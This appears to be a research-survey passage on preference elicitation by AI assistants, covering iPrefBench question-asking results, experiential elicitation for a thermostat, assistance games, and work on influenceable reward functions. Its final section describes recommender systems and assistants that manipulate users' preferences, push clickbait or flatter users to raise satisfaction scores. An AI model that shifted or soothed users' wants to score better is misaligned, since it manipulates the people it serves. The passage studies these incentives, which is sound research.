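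With more history, Qwen3.8-27B inferred more choices correctly but asked fewer of the questions it needed to. Its accuracy on choices that could be inferred from the log rose from about 35% with no history to 63% with the 50 most relevant events, and the full log brought no further improvement. Meanwhile, of the details that only the user could supply, the share it asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. In its written reasoning, the model often considered asking but then guessed, sometimes by reading too much into past behaviour.

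The researchers also tried adding a separate step before the task, in which the agent looked for gaps that the history couldn't fill and asked about them:

| | Tasks completed correctly | User-only details asked about | Requests that were necessary | Messages to the user per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, default | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, extra step | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
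| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, extra step | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

Each additional success took seven or eight extra messages. That is a reasonable price for a flight but probably not for a playlist.

Ten of the tasks involved preferences that had changed, such as a recent switch from window to aisle seats. On average, the agents matched the user's preferences less well on these tasks than on the whole benchmark, though ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The agents detected unavailable options on the screen more readily than conflicts in the user's history. When the user's preferred option was unavailable, they asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual.

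Two other 2026 benchmarks, VitaBench 2.0 and KnowU-Bench, also combine user histories with simulated users. According to Ning and colleagues, neither marks which details the history contains, so neither can measure whether a question was necessary. But iPrefBench doesn't test whether agents build up a useful memory. Every task starts afresh, and the details that only the user can supply mostly concern a single occasion, such as the size of a dinner party, so an agent gains nothing by saving an answer for next time.

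### Asking while the experience is fresh

People can misjudge how much they would like something they haven't tried. In *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, Hui and Boutilier (2012) describe an experiment, first presented in 2008, on a PowerPoint toolbar that suggested ways to highlight a phrase. They varied the number of icons, the number of steps the best icon saved and the difficulty of the task, which gave 18 outcomes. Each question was a form of standard gamble, a choice between one fixed outcome and a mixture of the best and worst outcomes.

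Thirteen people answered from descriptions and screenshots. Eight others completed ten highlighting tasks with each option before answering. For them, an 80% chance of the best outcome meant eight tasks with the best outcome and two with the worst. Their version took two hours instead of 30 minutes. The people who had used the toolbar generally valued its help more. The two groups' utilities differed significantly when all 18 outcomes were tested together, but such a test is fragile with only 21 people. Only one outcome differed significantly on its own. The experiment couldn't show which group's answers better predicted what its members would want in daily use.

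A short trial may even mislead people. Nine people who had a training session and then answered ordinary questions tended to value the toolbar less than those who had only read about it. Hui and Boutilier suggest that people quickly notice the effort of looking through icons but need longer to appreciate the time the toolbar saves. Eight more people had the training and then answered five hands-on questions before the ordinary ones. This took an hour, and their answers were closer to those of the full hands-on group.

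A system that someone uses regularly doesn't have to stage these experiences. It can wait for them to happen, for example by asking about short connections the day after the traveller has run through an airport. Perrault and Boutilier built this into a model called *experiential elicitation*, in which the cost of a question depends on what the user has been through recently. In simplified notation, comparing two situations costs

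cost = a + b · (D + E) + c / (1 + e^D)

where a, b and c are constants. D is how much the two situations differ, and E is how far they are from the most relevant situation the user has experienced, with older experiences counting as further away. The last term raises the cost when the situations are so similar that the user can hardly tell them apart. The user's answers also become less accurate as D and E grow.

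Perrault and Boutilier applied the model to a home heating and cooling system that responds to changing electricity prices. The system asks, for example, how much the user would need to save to accept a house one degree warmer for an hour. Its actions affect which questions the user can easily answer next, so an ideal plan might change the temperature slightly just to ask about it. They proved that any such problem can be written as a POMDP, but the heating and cooling problem had 3.5 million states before adding the user's unknown preferences.

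Their program used a simpler rule. Every hour it considered one question, which compared the likely results of its two best actions, and asked that question only if its EVOI exceeded its cost. To account for reuse of the answer, the program estimated the benefit over the next 50 hours and scaled it up to the whole experiment. Perrault and Boutilier note that this tends to overestimate the benefit, because an answer is probably most useful before conditions change.

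They tested the program for 1,000 simulated hours, using real weather data, electricity prices from Austin, Texas, and simulated users. The average results, after subtracting the cost of the questions, were:

| Strategy | Total value | Value with later hours discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Know the user's preferences from the start | $1,248 | $125 |
| Ask when EVOI exceeds cost | $892 | $65 |
| Ask every hour for 200 hours, then stop | $861 | $55 |
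| Ask every hour | $664 | $48 |
| Do nothing | $514 | $57 |

The right-hand column discounts each hour by 1%, so a dollar's worth of comfort a week later counts for less than 20 cents. On that measure, asking 200 questions at the start was slightly worse than doing nothing, and only the selective strategy was better than doing nothing.

The selective strategy asked about 180 questions over six weeks, which cost the user $58, compared with $348 for asking every hour. The average cost per question was similar ($0.32 instead of $0.35), so most of the saving came from asking fewer, more useful questions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for EVOI than for waiting until an experience is fresh. The selective strategy still asked more than four questions a day, and few people would tolerate that many from a thermostat.

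In a second test, the program went through 500 hours of winter, 500 hours of summer and the same winter hours again. The quality of its decisions fell by about 17% when summer began, because it hadn't learned what users wanted in hot weather. The selective strategy asked more questions in response, but not when winter returned, because users' earlier answers were still useful. A strategy with a fixed limit of 250 questions had asked them all before summer and couldn't adapt.

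Only the conditions changed in this test, not the users' underlying preferences. A system that discarded old answers whenever behaviour shifted would have had to learn the users' winter preferences twice. It is better to store each answer with the circumstances in which the user gave it.

### Acting, watching and asking in one plan

In Boutilier's POMDP, the system asks questions and then makes a final decision that ends the interview. In an *assistance game*, the user and the assistant can both act at each step, and each sees what the other did. Both are scored by the user's utility function, which only the user knows. Asking a question is one of the assistant's possible actions, so the assistant can mix questions with other actions instead of holding a separate interview. For example, a travel assistant could hold a refundable fare and ask about hotels while it waits to see whether the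 traveller keeps the fare.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of plans for the two players also reduces to solving a POMDP. The hidden part is again the utility function, and the assistant needs to track only the current situation and its belief about that function. Here, though, the user is also a player and may have reason to teach the assistant.

In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. If the person considers only their own output, they will make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot will infer a clear preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50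 of each, worth 50.

A system that treats every action as an ordinary choice will misread people who act this way. Users of film and music services may already do something similar when they skip a song they like so that the service won't recommend more like it. However, teaching works only if people know how the system will interpret their actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow their half of the plan.

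*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 result by Rohin Shah and others that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning does. One reason is that it can do useful work while still learning, and can choose work that keeps its options open. *AssistanceZero* (2025) adds that assistants should complement what their users do, whereas code-completion tools mainly predict what users will type.

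Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the user's preferences never change, while Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied a repeated game in which preferences can change every round. The user acts on the current preference, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both then see how well the round went. The researchers gave the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for this game. Over time, the average result approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of plans would have achieved. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share.

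Progress towards that level can be slow. Halving the remaining shortfall takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the user and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. That could suit an assistant that someone uses all day but not one that books two flights a year. The user must also follow a prescribed method, under which they rarely change how they signal, so that the assistant can keep up.

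Another condition of the guarantee matters more over months of use. The preferences may change, but their whole sequence must be fixed before the game starts, so nothing the assistant does can affect them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if later preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

### When the system changes what people want

Planning over a long period makes it worthwhile to ask a question that loses 5 once and gains 1 per booking, but it can also make it worthwhile to change the user's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. The first one he sees scores −100 by his current preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores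 +100. A system that maximises Bob's total score, judging each step by his preferences at the time, won't show him conspiracy theories if it plans one step ahead, but will if it plans three or more steps ahead.

As with the leading questions described earlier, maximising satisfaction is enough to make a system manipulate people, even if nobody designed it to. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of problems where the user's preferences can change only once, influencing the user becomes optimal over a long enough period if it leads to a higher average score.

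Shorter planning removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets a click now but lowers the user's trust in the recommendations later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. A system that plans further ahead takes the loss of trust into account. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning.

They then compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each:

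| What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the user's preferences at that moment | Rewards making the user easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction by the user's final preferences | Ignores earlier objections, so rewards influence even more |
| Satisfaction by the user's initial preferences | Can keep the user from changing their mind |
| Satisfaction by the preferences the user would have had without the system | Can't credit the system for improving on those preferences |
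| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how preferences develop | May rule out almost every action |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Still rewards clickbait, and prevents useful planning |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences judged to be correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| Improvements that leave the user no worse off by any preferences they might come to hold | May leave doing nothing as the only option |

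Using the initial preferences can also push people towards lives they dislike, even though it looks safe. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write, and it will keep doing so after he becomes a poet and hates it, because it still uses his original preferences.

The last objective in the table is the paper's own proposal for allowing beneficial influence. It would permit a language tutor that every version of the user is glad to have had, but in Bob's case it permits no influence at all. It is probably too strict as a general goal, though it could work as a test for actions likely to change what the user wants.

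These are small invented examples, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every set of preferences the user might have and how its actions would change them. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often real assistants would cause such changes. The researchers cite clickbait and chatbots that flatter their users as existing behaviour that fits the theory.

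Developers could measure how much personalisation makes preferences drift by switching it off for a random group of users for a few months. As with randomised questions, this would show only average effects. Someone would also still have to judge which changes are good, since a successful health assistant should change what people order.

Even with a measure of drift, a user's earlier and later wishes can conflict. In the paper's opening example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that pleases her more than constant encouragement to eat well. It would be better to address the conflict when Alice makes the rule, by asking her what the assistant should do if she changes her mind. She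 might choose a reminder of her reasons or a day's delay. Answering would take her a few seconds and could guide how the assistant handles hundreds of meals.
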